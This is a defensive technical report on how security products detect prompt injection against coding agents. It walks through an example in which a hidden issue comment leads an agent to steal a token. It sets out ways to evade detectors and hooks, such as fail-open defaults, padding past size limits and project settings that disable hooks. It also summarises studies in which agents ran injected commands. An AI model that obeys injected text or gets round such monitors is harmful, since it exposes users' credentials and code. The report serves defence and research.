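In the earlier example, a developer asks a terminal agent to fix issue 123, and a hidden comment in the issue tells the agent to steal an access token. A browser extension captures none of the six events. The developer types the prompt in a terminal (event 1), the harness fetches the issue and exchanges messages with the model over its own connections (events 2 to 4), and the command and its child process run outside the browser (events 5 and 6). The developer might have opened the issue in Chrome beforehand, but GitHub is not an AI chat site, and the page wouldn't have displayed the comment.

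CrowdStrike's network sensor can see more if the developer uses Windows and a supported agent. It can read the typed prompt from event 1 when the harness first sends it to the model, although that prompt is harmless. At event 2, the agent downloads the issue from GitHub. The sensor probably doesn't analyse this download, because it monitors traffic to supported AI applications.

The sensor's first real chance to detect the injection comes at event 3, when the harness sends the issue, including the hidden comment, to the model. Under the default setting, the product would probably treat the issue as part of an intermediate step and leave it out of its analysis. If the customer has turned that setting off, the detector receives the raw text and has a fair chance of flagging it. At event 4, the model's response contains the attacker's command. Sensor version 8.10 can capture responses, but the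 customer would again need to change the default setting and add a rule.

Event 5 takes place entirely on the machine and produces no AI traffic. At event 6, the child process sends the token to the attacker's server, which isn't an AI service. Other parts of the Falcon software monitor processes and connections and might record both events, but they don't evaluate the text of the issue.

Even a correct detection at event 3 would not stop the theft, because network inspection only raises alerts and the harness could run the command seconds later. The alert would still be useful if it led someone to revoke the stolen token before the attacker used it, and it would show investigators where the attack came from.

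### Company proxies and encrypted traffic

Many companies also inspect traffic at a web proxy, a server that sits between their employees' computers and the internet. Almost all of this traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, so the proxy has to decrypt it first. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Behind TLS-Inspecting Proxies*, explains how this works for Codex:

1. Codex tries to open an encrypted connection to OpenAI.
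2. The proxy intercepts the attempt and presents its own certificate in place of OpenAI's.
3. If Codex accepts the certificate, the proxy opens a second encrypted connection to OpenAI and passes data between the two. It can read everything in the middle.

Codex accepts the proxy's certificate only if it trusts the company's root certificate behind it. Browsers generally trust a root certificate once the company has installed it in the operating system. Developer tools often keep their own list of trusted certificates or accept only a particular one, in which case the connection fails. Zscaler, a large proxy vendor, says this makes traditional inspection of developer tools "often completely ineffective", but it was promoting its own remedy, which automates inspection for more than 30 such tools.

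The main coding agents have become easier to inspect. Vaughan reports that Codex used to handle certificates separately for logins, API calls and streaming, which left gaps, but that a single system has covered every outbound connection since version 0.129.0. The evidence for Claude Code is slightly less clear. Cato Networks' *Fixing TLS Inspection Issues for Claude Code* warns that the agent may reject Cato's certificate even when the operating system trusts it, and tells customers to set an environment variable that points to the certificate. Anthropic says Claude Code trusts the operating system's certificates by default, so most proxies work without extra configuration, except on installations that use an older version of Node.js, the software that runs some copies of Claude Code. Cato's advice may date from before Anthropic changed the default, or apply mainly to those installations.

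A company can avoid the problem by exempting developer tools from inspection, which Zscaler lists as an option for its customers. The agents then work normally, but the proxy can't read anything they send.

The proxy must also interpret the raw data it decrypts. Cloudflare notes that web applications such as ChatGPT and Gemini often use undocumented private interfaces, which make it hard for security products to find the prompt in the traffic. Cloudflare therefore supports a specific set of tools, as the extension vendors do. The custom topics that could catch the merger discussion work with ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Claude.

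In the example attack, a proxy that decrypts all of the machine's traffic handles the traffic in events 2, 3, 4 and 6. It could in principle scan the issue as it arrives from GitHub, before the model receives it. But a product that looks for prompts in traffic to AI tools won't do that, and a company that scanned every download for injected instructions would face the false-alarm problem at its worst. At event 6, the proxy could refuse to connect to an unfamiliar server without analysing the issue's text.

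Proxies also miss computers whose traffic takes another route. Cato recommends its browser plugin for these computers, such as contractors' managed laptops that don't always connect through its network. It recommends the proxy for traffic beyond browser-based AI.

### The argument for a separate endpoint sensor

In *The Key Layer in AI Security*, Lior Drihem (2026) of Prompt Security argues that neither a proxy nor ordinary endpoint software is enough. Drihem says companies need two local sensors, both of which Prompt Security sells: a browser extension for AI on the web, and a dedicated program on the computer for agents and local models.

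An agent can read files, run commands and use a local MCP server without sending anything useful across the network, and a model running locally may send nothing at all. Existing endpoint software can report that a process is running, but according to Drihem it can't inspect prompts or control which data sources an assistant may use. Two employees can also run the same assistant with very different risks if only one has connected it to sensitive systems, and a company that can only allow or block the whole program can't treat them differently.

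Drihem is right that the browser and the terminal need different sensors, and competitors have reached the same conclusion. The case against network inspection is weaker for the most common coding agents. Claude Code and Codex normally use cloud models, so the harness has to send over the network everything the model needs to read. An inspecting proxy or a sensor like CrowdStrike's can intercept that text, including any hostile instructions, if the company has configured it to. The case is stronger for local models and for commands, which run on the machine regardless of what the network sensor has captured.

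Drihem also writes that the dedicated sensor can analyse an agent's behaviour and prevent leaks "before execution". That would be an advantage over a product that only reports, but the article gives no detection rates and describes no tests. Running a sensor on the developer's computer is also not enough by itself. CrowdStrike's network sensor runs there, but by default it leaves out the steps in which the agent reads other people's text.

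## What API gateways, MCP proxies and agent hooks can see

API gateways, MCP proxies and agent hooks can inspect much of the text that CrowdStrike's network sensor skips by default. All three can block traffic as well as report it, but only when someone has routed that traffic through them.

### Gateways and direct API calls

To put a gateway in front of Claude Code, a company mainly has to change the address where the agent sends its requests. As Anthropic explains, the gateway then checks the developer's identity, applies the company's rules and forwards the request with the company's own credential.

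An AIDR product checks once before the request goes out and again when the answer returns. CrowdStrike's *Gateway Collectors* lists seven supported gateways, including the open-source LiteLLM. According to CrowdStrike's *LiteLLM AI Gateway Collector*, LiteLLM sends CrowdStrike the system, user and assistant messages from each request, along with any tool definitions. After the model answers, LiteLLM sends the same messages again with the answer added. Blocking the request prevents the model from reading any hostile issue it contains.

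The gateway receives every file and tool result that the model does, but the detector may receive less. Bifrost, another gateway with a CrowdStrike integration, inspects tool definitions, tool calls and tool results. According to CrowdStrike's *TrueFoundry AI Gateway Collector*, TrueFoundry's gateway forwards only prompts and completions, not MCP tool content. The LiteLLM documentation doesn't mention tool results by name. Anthropic's API carries them inside user messages, so the detector may well get them, but a customer should test this. Kong's *Route Claude CLI traffic through AI Gateway and AWS Bedrock* shows how to log every request and response that passes through Kong's gateway. Those logs would at least show what there was to inspect.

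The model's answers are harder to check because models stream them, sending small pieces as they generate them. Anthropic requires a gateway to pass these pieces on immediately, since waiting for the full answer stalls Claude Code. A detector that needs the full answer can't meet this requirement. TrueFoundry skips the output check for streamed answers, and Kong's *CrowdStrike Falcon AIDR Request* lists them as unsupported. In the example attack, these two gateways could check the context at event 3 but probably not the attacker's command at event 4.

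Anthropic's setup guide also describes a real example of the false-alarm problem. Web application firewalls look for scripts attackers try to plant in web pages. Source code and XML-style tags in Claude Code's requests match the same rules, so a firewall in front of the gateway rejects real coding sessions even though short test requests pass. Anthropic tells companies to exempt the gateway from this inspection. A prompt injection detector could raise similar false alarms if its vendor tuned it on short chat messages.

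A company that writes its own agent can skip the gateway and call the detector from its code. In the examples in CrowdStrike's *Application Collectors*, the program sends a list of messages, receives a verdict, and can then cancel the request, inform the user or continue. The programmer decides what gets checked and how to respond, so the detector never receives a tool result that the program doesn't send, and a "blocked" verdict has no effect unless the code acts on it. This method is of little use for Claude Code or Codex, because the customer didn't write the harness.

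### Personal subscriptions and cloud sessions

Requests can still go through the gateway when a developer logs in with a personal subscription. Anthropic explains that if a company sets only the gateway's address, requests go through the gateway but carry the developer's own claude.ai login. They bypass the gateway only if the address is missing or points elsewhere.

A company can prevent that on machines it manages by setting the address in managed settings, which a developer can't override from the command line. Since version 2.1.285, the company can also make Claude Code refuse to connect to any other destination. Anthropic's desktop app and the machines that run automated builds, among others, need separate configuration. These controls don't cover a developer's personal laptop.

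Cloud sessions are a larger gap. Anthropic explains that a session in an Anthropic-hosted environment doesn't read the settings file on the developer's machine, so a gateway address in that file has no effect there. Administrators can't turn cloud sessions off with a managed setting, and Anthropic refers them to the controls in its admin console.

Hooks can cover many of these sessions. Claude Code fires the same hook events in the cloud as on a laptop, and organisations on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can deliver hooks through settings sent from Anthropic's servers. The collector would still need its access token and a network connection to CrowdStrike in the cloud environment. Claude Tag and the remote version of Cowork, two other Anthropic products that run in the cloud, don't receive these settings. A cloud session under a personal account presumably doesn't either, because the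 feature is part of the organisation's plan.

Server delivery also requires a direct connection to Anthropic, so it doesn't reach sessions that use a gateway. If a company uses a gateway on its laptops and its developers also work in the cloud, it has to maintain the same policy in two places.

### MCP proxies

An agent's configuration includes a command to start each local MCP server. To install CrowdStrike's proxy, the customer puts the proxy's launch command in front of the server's, as CrowdStrike's *Agentic Collectors* explains. The agent then starts the proxy, which starts the server and relays messages between it and the agent. The proxy sends CrowdStrike the server's list of tools and the input and result of each tool call. A remote server needs a helper program that makes it look like a local one.

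CrowdStrike demonstrates the proxy with a tool that counts the Rs in "strawberry". The tool's description tells the model to pass its full system instructions as a parameter. With blocking turned on, the agent receives no tools from the server that provides this one. An MCP proxy is well placed to catch this kind of tool poisoning because it reads the description before the model does.

Another CrowdStrike demonstration shows how altering text can go wrong. A program looks up an employee by social security number. The proxy masks most of the number before the request reaches the server, so the server finds no match and returns an empty list. CrowdStrike presents this as a way to protect the record. But if the lookup had been legitimate, the agent would have concluded that the employee had no record.

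The proxy's main limitation is that it can't see Claude Code's built-in tools, which run shell commands, read and edit files, and fetch web pages without using MCP. The proxy can scan the hidden comment at event 2 and block it if the agent fetches issue 123 through a GitHub MCP server, but not if the agent downloads the issue with a shell command. In both cases, it misses the attacker's command at event 5, which goes to the shell. Each MCP server also needs its own wrapper, so the proxy doesn't cover a server that a developer adds later unless the company controls which servers the agent may load.

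### Claude Code's hooks

CrowdStrike's Claude Code collector requires no software installation. The customer pastes configuration into Claude Code's settings, and Claude Code then sends three kinds of event to CrowdStrike's servers and waits for a verdict on each. The table combines CrowdStrike's description of the collector with Anthropic's hooks reference.

| Hook event | When it fires | What it contains | What CrowdStrike can do |
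|---|---|---|---|
| UserPromptSubmit | Before the model processes a prompt | The submitted text, including pasted text | Block |
| PreToolUse | Before a tool call runs | The tool's name and input, such as the full shell command | Block or alter |
| PostToolUse | After a tool call succeeds | The input and the result | Block or alter |

A hook that runs after a tool call can't stop the tool, but it can replace the result before the model reads it. That may be enough if the tool only fetched an issue, but it's too late if a shell command has already sent out a password. CrowdStrike doesn't specify whether its block at this stage removes the result or only adds a warning. Anthropic provides a separate field for replacing results, but if the replacement for a built-in tool's result is in the wrong format, Claude Code ignores it and gives the model the original.

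The collector has two good chances to detect the example attack. Just after event 2, it receives the raw issue, including the hidden comment. Just before event 5, it receives the command that reads the access token and sends it away. Even if the comment looks like an ordinary bug report, the command may look suspicious. No other perimeter product both receives the text and can stop the command on the machine.

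The collector sends each event to CrowdStrike for evaluation as it happens. Events from one session share an identifier, so an analyst can connect them later. CrowdStrike doesn't describe comparing a tool result with the developer's original request, though a detector would often need that comparison to tell an injection from a legitimate instruction.

### Text that reaches the model without a hook

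CrowdStrike says the collector doesn't monitor model responses, extended thinking (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), system prompts or subagent context. A subagent is an agent that the main agent starts to do part of a job.

Some of these exclusions matter less than they seem to. If a response contains a tool call, the collector receives that call before it runs. Anthropic says a subagent's tool calls fire the same hooks as the main agent's, so CrowdStrike's subagent exclusion presumably covers the subagent's instructions and conversation, not its commands.

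Anthropic's hook reference points to other gaps, in which outside text reaches the model without passing through any of the three events:

- **Files mentioned with @.** If a developer types @ and a file name, Claude Code by default inserts the file's contents while it builds the prompt. There is no tool call, so no tool hook fires. An administrator can turn this off.
- **Rule files.** Loading a CLAUDE.md file triggers a separate event, which can only report. CrowdStrike's collector doesn't use it.
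- **Tool descriptions.** None of the three events contains the list of tools that an MCP server offers, so a poisoned description needs an MCP proxy or a gateway to catch it.
- **Output of failed commands.** PostToolUse fires only if the tool succeeds. A failure triggers a different event, which the collector doesn't use either.

The gap for failed commands probably matters most in everyday work, because failing tests are routine. A test suite that finds a bug normally exits with an error code, which Claude Code counts as a failure, and the model then reads the output. In Anthropic's bug-fixing example, CrowdStrike's collector would probably not have received the output of the first test run. An attacker who can add a test to a project could make that test print hostile instructions and then fail. The collector could still stop any command the model requested as a result, but it would have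 to assess the command without having received the instructions that led to it.

### When the detector doesn't answer

By default, Claude Code fails open, meaning it lets the action proceed if CrowdStrike's server is unreachable, returns an error or takes too long. The default time limit is 30 seconds for a prompt and 600 seconds for most other events. A stalled server could therefore delay a command for ten minutes before the command goes through Claude Code's normal permission checks.

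Since version 2.1.295, an administrator can add the setting `onFailure: "block"`, which stops the prompt or the tool call if the check fails. CrowdStrike's sample configuration doesn't include it. A customer who copies the sample and forgets to supply the access token will get an error message in each session, but Claude Code will carry on without the check. Even with the setting, a check that fails after a tool call can't undo the call, and probably only warns the model.

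Other products that connect to the same CrowdStrike service differ in what they do when the check fails. Aembit's MCP gateway also fails open by default, according to the company's *CrowdStrike AIDR Content Security*. LiteLLM's *CrowdStrike AIDR* describes the opposite default, in which the gateway blocks the request. Developers then can't work during an outage, which is presumably why so many products fail open.

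Long texts can cause the same kind of failure. Aembit reports that CrowdStrike rejects content above a certain size, but Aembit doesn't say what the limit is. Large tool results are the most common cause, and retrying doesn't help because the content is still too large.

The same limit seems likely to apply to the Claude Code collector. If it does, Claude Code would treat the rejection as a failed check and pass the uninspected result to the model. An attacker could then evade the detector by padding a file with harmless text. But Claude Code shortens very large shell output before the model receives it, so the attacker would have to put the instructions in the part that remains.

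A gateway could reach the limit during ordinary work, because each request includes the whole conversation. With LiteLLM's default, a session that exceeded the limit would stop working. The company might then switch to failing open, which would leave the longest sessions uninspected.

### Why managed settings matter

The collector is an entry in a settings file, so a developer who can edit the file can remove it. Claude Code also has a setting that disables all hooks, which a developer can apply to a single session from the command line. Project settings override user settings, so a hostile repository might be able to turn off a collector installed in the developer's user settings.

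An administrator puts managed settings in a protected location or delivers them from a server. Hooks in these settings keep running even if a user or project disables all hooks, so CrowdStrike recommends managed settings for company deployments.

If a company delivers settings both from Anthropic's servers and in a file on each machine, Claude Code by default uses the server's settings and ignores most of the file, including its hooks. So if an administrator installs the collector through the file and a colleague later sets an unrelated option in Anthropic's console, the collector stops running. The developer gets no warning, although Claude Code's status page lists the skipped sources. The administrator can prevent this by setting Claude Code to merge the sources or by putting the hooks in the server's settings.

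The first time Claude Code runs on a machine, a session can also open before the server-delivered settings arrive. If the download fails, Claude Code continues without them by default, but a stricter option makes it exit instead.

Another possible weakness is that any settings file can define a list of web addresses to which hooks may send data, and Claude Code then applies that list to all hooks that use the web, including managed ones. Based on Anthropic's description, a project could apparently stop the managed collector from running by defining a list that omits CrowdStrike's address. An administrator should be able to prevent this by adding that address to the managed list, because Claude Code merges the lists from different files.

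### Products that combine positions

Cisco's DefenseClaw can use hooks and a gateway together. The *Claude Code* page of its documentation describes a standard setup that uses hooks and Claude Code's exported activity records. In this setup, enforcement is off and Claude Code sends requests directly to the model provider. If the customer turns enforcement on, DefenseClaw starts a proxy on the developer's machine and routes Claude Code's requests through it. The proxy can then inspect the model's responses and the full context, which should include the rule files and failed test output that the hooks miss.

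DefenseClaw can block at five hook events. Three are the same as CrowdStrike's. The fourth fires when Claude Code is about to ask for permission, and the fifth fires when the model finishes responding and includes the text of the final response. DefenseClaw can also pause a risky tool call and ask the developer to approve it.

By default, DefenseClaw runs its detection on the developer's machine, matching fixed text patterns rather than using a language model as a judge. Source code therefore isn't sent to an outside detection service, but fixed patterns are easier to evade by rewording. Cisco suggests recording activity for at least a week before turning on enforcement. DefenseClaw's hooks fail open by default.

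Palo Alto Networks sells an endpoint product, Koi, that follows an agent's whole session. According to the company's *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* (2026), Koi shows the user account, the models and the agent's extensions, along with a timeline of shell commands, file access and blocked actions. It also flags Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Antigravity sessions where the account's email domain doesn't match the customer's. On machines where it is installed, Koi can therefore flag personal logins that a gateway might never see.

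Administrators can write rules for shell commands, files, MCP tools and network requests, and Koi blocks the action or asks the developer. The announcement doesn't explain how Koi collects each kind of activity, and it gives no detection rates. A session timeline would make an attack much easier to investigate, but it doesn't show that Koi would recognise an attack in time.

### What a command says and what it does

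Hooks check the text of a command, so a small change in wording can get a command past a rule. Anthropic warns administrators that a rule against `curl`, a common download program, matches the text of the command Claude writes, so it misses `/usr/bin/curl` or a `curl` command wrapped inside another shell command. A good detector can recognise these variants.

A detector can't recognise something that the command doesn't contain. Suppose issue 123 asks the agent to run `./reproduce.sh`, a script that came with the project. The hook receives the script's name but not its contents, so the command is the same whether the script reproduces a bug or downloads a second program from the attacker's server and runs it.

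The collector receives the script's contents if the agent writes the script or reads it first, but an agent can run a file without reading it. Anthropic offers an experimental hook that starts another agent to examine files before the hook decides, which could help with a simple script. The second agent couldn't determine what the attacker's server will send, because the server can return a harmless file during the inspection and a malicious one afterwards.

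After the script finishes, the hook receives its printed output, but a script can steal a token without printing anything about it. Claude Code can sometimes list the files that a shell command changed in the project, but Anthropic describes the list as best effort and advises against using it to enforce a policy. The list also wouldn't include network connections.

An operating-system sensor can observe the script's effects, even if the agent's command looked harmless. On Macs, for example, Koi can log each program that starts, including its location and digital fingerprint, and block programs that run from temporary folders. However, the sensor can't detect that the instruction came from a stranger's issue. Developers also run scripts and download programs all day, so a script that uses only standard tools may look like normal work. Sandboxes and limits on network access avoid some of this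 difficulty because they work without recognising an attack.

### The six events from every position

The table applies to a developer who runs Claude Code in a terminal on a company-managed Windows machine, with each product set to inspect as much as it can. "Seen" means the product can inspect and block the event, though its detector may still misclassify it. The gateway column applies only if the gateway passes tool results to the detector.

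| Event | Browser extension | Network sensor | API gateway | MCP proxy | Hooks | Operating-system sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer types the prompt | Unseen | Seen but not blockable | Seen, when the harness sends it | Unseen | Seen | Unseen |
| 2. Agent fetches the issue | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Seen if the agent uses an MCP server | Seen | Connection only, not the text |
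| 3. Harness sends the context | Unseen | Seen but not blockable | Seen | Unseen | Unseen | Connection only, not the text |
| 4. Model returns the command | Unseen | Seen but not blockable | Seen if the gateway can check answers sent in pieces | Unseen | Unseen until just before event 5 | Unseen |
| 5. Harness runs the command | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Seen, as text only | Seen; blocking depends on the product |
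| 6. Child process sends the token | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Seen; blocking depends on the product |

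## Experiments that measure how often coding agents are hijacked

Detecting an attack is useful only to the extent that the agent would otherwise have obeyed the injected instructions. Several groups have planted hostile instructions in controlled experiments and measured how often agents obeyed them. The rates range from well under 1% to about 95%. Some of that spread comes from differences between models, and much of the rest comes from differences in test design.

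### Poisoned rule files in 2025

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested two AI code editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with a framework the researchers built, AIShellJack. They took five rule files from a popular public collection, paired each with an open-source project, and inserted one of 314 malicious instructions into the rule file. The commands in these instructions came from a library that security teams use to test their monitoring software, and ranged from listing environment variables to creating user accounts. The researchers removed words like "steal" from the instructions, added that the commands were for debugging, and placed them under a heading that called them mandatory. They then asked the editor to refactor the project and logged the commands it ran.

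Both editors had permission to run any command without asking. When Cursor chose the model automatically, 67% to 84% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. The success rate evidently depended on the editor as well as the model. On one TypeScript project, 52% of attacks on Copilot succeeded with Claude 4 Sonnet and 41% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 69% and 77% of attacks on Cursor with the same two models.

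These models date from mid-2025, so the rates are out of date. The scoring was also lenient, because a command counted as a success if it matched only a fifth of the expected one. This probably didn't inflate the results much, since a manual check of 339 tests found that about 90% of the successes had completed the whole attack. The mix of attacks affects the overall rates more. Of the 314 instructions, 56 only gathered information about the machine or its surroundings, and 91% of those worked, compared with 56% of the nine that sent data out.

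The attacks' success depended heavily on their framing. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, one version with weaker framing never succeeded and another succeeded once. The attacks would have been fairly easy to detect, because a detector could learn to flag a "mandatory first step" in a rule file.

An attacker can give a coding agent a goal and leave it to work out the commands, which makes the commands harder to predict and a list of forbidden commands less useful. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that was instructed to find cloud credentials. It started searching the whole disk, but this was inefficient, so it narrowed the search to the home directory.

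### Instructions in error messages

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the hostile text in an error message. In its scenario, a developer's agent is repairing a failed test that calls a service the attacker controls. The service returns an error with a plausible explanation and presents the attacker's instruction as the next step in the repair.

They ran ten attacks against four versions of a small to-do application, with five models and 15 trials of each combination. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of the 3,000 trials (94.8%). Their definition of success was stricter than AIShellJack's. For example, an attack counted as credential theft only if a fake key reached the attacker's server.

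Those trials used mini-swe-agent, a research harness. With commercial products in their default configurations, the rate fell to 61.3% for Codex running GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% for Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, across 150 trials each. Success rates varied widely between attacks. Both products disclosed the machine's IP address every time, and neither changed a file's permissions or added the attacker's login key in any trial. The fake SSH key reached the attacker in 93% of Codex trials and 60% of Claude Code trials.

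Fu and colleagues then replaced the explicit commands in three poorly performing attacks with vaguer diagnostic language. The permission and login-key attacks, which had never worked on either product, now succeeded in 33% to 47% of trials. Part of the products' earlier resistance therefore depended on how the attacks were worded. The vaguer messages would also contain less for a text detector to recognise.

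Another experiment kept the text identical and changed only where the agent found it. Each rate below comes from 45 trials in mini-swe-agent.

| Where the instruction appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Project document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log file | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Error returned by the service | 93.3% | 97.8% |

A detector that receives only the text would have to give the same verdict in all three cases, even though the danger differs by a factor of ten or more. Some products also miss the most dangerous location. CrowdStrike's Claude Code collector, for example, probably doesn't receive the output of failed commands.

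The attacker in this study has unusual access and can rewrite the errors of a service that the developer's team is working on. A stranger who can only post an issue can't do that. The 60% rates therefore apply to a malicious colleague or a compromised service, and are weak evidence of the risk from the average GitHub issue.

Fu and colleagues also tried defending the agents through their system prompts. With a general warning about unsafe instructions in tool output, attacks still succeeded in 94.7% of trials against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 66.0% against GPT-5.4-mini. A detailed list of forbidden actions cut these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable legitimate tasks.

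### Rule files that swap a package

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* uses an automated search to write the passage that makes an agent import, say, `numpy_hl` instead of the real package `numpy`:

1. A language model criticises the current passage, proposes a strategy and writes three new versions.
2. A simulated coding agent tries ten programming tasks with each version in its rule file.
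3. The search keeps the five versions that most often make the attacker's package name appear anywhere in the simulated agent's work.
4. The process repeats for 20 rounds.

The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's agent. For safety, the researchers hosted their fake packages on a private registry, and the packages only printed a message.

The researchers report how often the generated programs import the fake package and how often they also run and activate it. When the search used the same harness and model as the victim, these rates averaged 79% and 68%. When the researchers transferred a passage to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the import rate was between 31% and 59%, depending on the package. For Cursor, it was between 69% and 98%.

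Most of the tasks involved writing a short program from scratch. On 43 tasks that required changes across several files of an existing project, the import rate was only 18.6%. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the malicious passage making up a smaller share of what the model reads. Much professional coding resembles these larger tasks, so the higher figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary work.

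With the harness held constant, more capable models tended to import the fake package more often, perhaps because they follow rule files more faithfully. GPT-5.5 did so in 98% of tasks that called for pandas, a data-analysis package, but in only 39% of those that called for numpy.

The researchers also read the records of Claude Code's work on all 87 numpy tasks. The attack succeeded in 27. In another 33, Claude imported the fake package, got an error because it wasn't installed, and went back to numpy. So Claude initially followed the attacker's instruction in 60 tasks, and the missing package stopped more than half of those attacks. Claude refused out of suspicion in 16 tasks, and in three others it recognised the injection as an attack but complied anyway.

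### Attacks on live GitHub workflows

For each run, *GitInject* created a temporary GitHub repository, submitted a malicious contribution, let an AI provider's real workflow process it, and checked the result. It ran each attack five times. The hostile text was either in the pull request's description or in a rule file that the pull request added. The table shows how many attacks worked against six of the nine models in the main comparison.

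| Model | Text in the description | Text in a rule file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Most models resisted instructions in the description, but both rule-file attacks succeeded against seven of the nine. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in this comparison. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because an attack that fails in all five runs could still have a true success rate as high as 43%.

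One of the two rule-file attacks stole an access token. The other added a security module with a subtle flaw, along with a rule file with an instruction for reviewers to leave such code to a separate team. Claude's review didn't mention the flaw, although Claude had flagged it in a run without the rule file. The second attack produces no suspicious command for a hook to block, so a detector would have to catch the rule file, which looks like ordinary project guidance.

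The researchers also compared their live results with three simulated benchmarks across 69 possible attack routes, of which 14 worked on GitHub. AgentDojo missed ten of the 14, and the other two benchmarks missed all of them. One reason is that GitHub's standard checkout step leaves an access token in a configuration file, which the simulated machines didn't contain. AgentDojo also predicted eight successes that the real infrastructure blocked. None of the benchmarks was designed for build pipelines, but the mismatch shows that a simulated success rate can be too high or too low.

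### Results for newer models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition supported by several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In the coding scenarios, 2.5% of attempts succeeded. Across all scenarios, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

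In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and also hide it from the user. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they needed to cause. That is reasonable for an attacker with less information, but the rates average over all attempts, including failed experiments, so a skilled attacker with a tested prompt could succeed much more often.

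Developers publish some of their results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table gives the results for models using extended thinking, first without and then with probes, a safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them.

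| Model | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

Shade had trained on these same scenarios, which a real attacker couldn't do. But it had trained against earlier models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 might succeed more often. Shade's training could also explain some of Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8.

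Anthropic's card also includes an external benchmark of indirect injections, apparently run on models without added safeguards. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in that family. The chances against the two other GPT-5.6 models were 30.4% and 43.9%. With a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for Sol. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, though the attacks came from a red-teaming competition. Anthropic says the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because participants had attacked that model directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the external benchmark.

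OpenAI and Google have published less detail than Anthropic. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures and found that only Anthropic reported how attack success rates grew with repeated attempts and changed with safeguards on or off. The competition offers some outside evidence of Google's progress. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

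### Why the rates are not comparable

Results for Claude Opus 4.5 differ widely across several of these tests. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded, while 2.5% of the replayed attacks did. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

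The number of attempts explains only part of the difference. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time instead of 63%. Presumably almost every attempt fails in some scenarios, while one of the first few succeeds in others. The percentage of attempts that succeed therefore can't be calculated from the percentage of scenarios with at least one success, or vice versa.

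The studies also differ in what the attacker controlled and what counted as success.

| Test | What the attacker controlled | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Cursor and Copilot | A rule file the developer had adopted | A command matching part of the attack | 41–84% |
| Fu and colleagues, Codex and Claude Code | A service the agent was debugging | The complete action | 59–61% |
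| *Package Hallucination Attacks*, Claude Code | A rule file the developer had adopted | An import of the fake package | 31–59% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, coding scenarios | One passage in a file or other outside source | The harmful action, usually also hidden from the user | 2.5% |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 without probes | Content in 40 coding scenarios | The attacker's goal in one attempt | 0.4–0.6% |

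The agents in the first three tests and in *GitInject* could act without a person's approval. A developer who reads each command might stop some of these attacks, although few of the paid testers in Anthropic's auto mode study refused a clearly dangerous command.

Newer models resist more attacks in tests that hold the scenarios constant, such as Shade's. But the table's drop from 84% to 0.5% can't be attributed to newer models alone, because the attacks also move from trusted rule files to less trusted content. No published result here shows how Opus 5 would respond to the error messages that worked against Sonnet 4.5.

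### How much risk a detector could remove

If *a* is the share of attacks that the agent carries out and *d* is the share of those that the detector stops, the detector prevents *a* × *d* of all attacks from succeeding.

Anthropic's probes give a rough idea of *d*. They removed about 70% of the successful attempts against Opus 4.8 and 68% of those against Opus 5, but only 9% of those against Mythos 5, where the difference could be noise. A third-party security product might do better or worse, since none of these experiments put one between the attacker and the agent.

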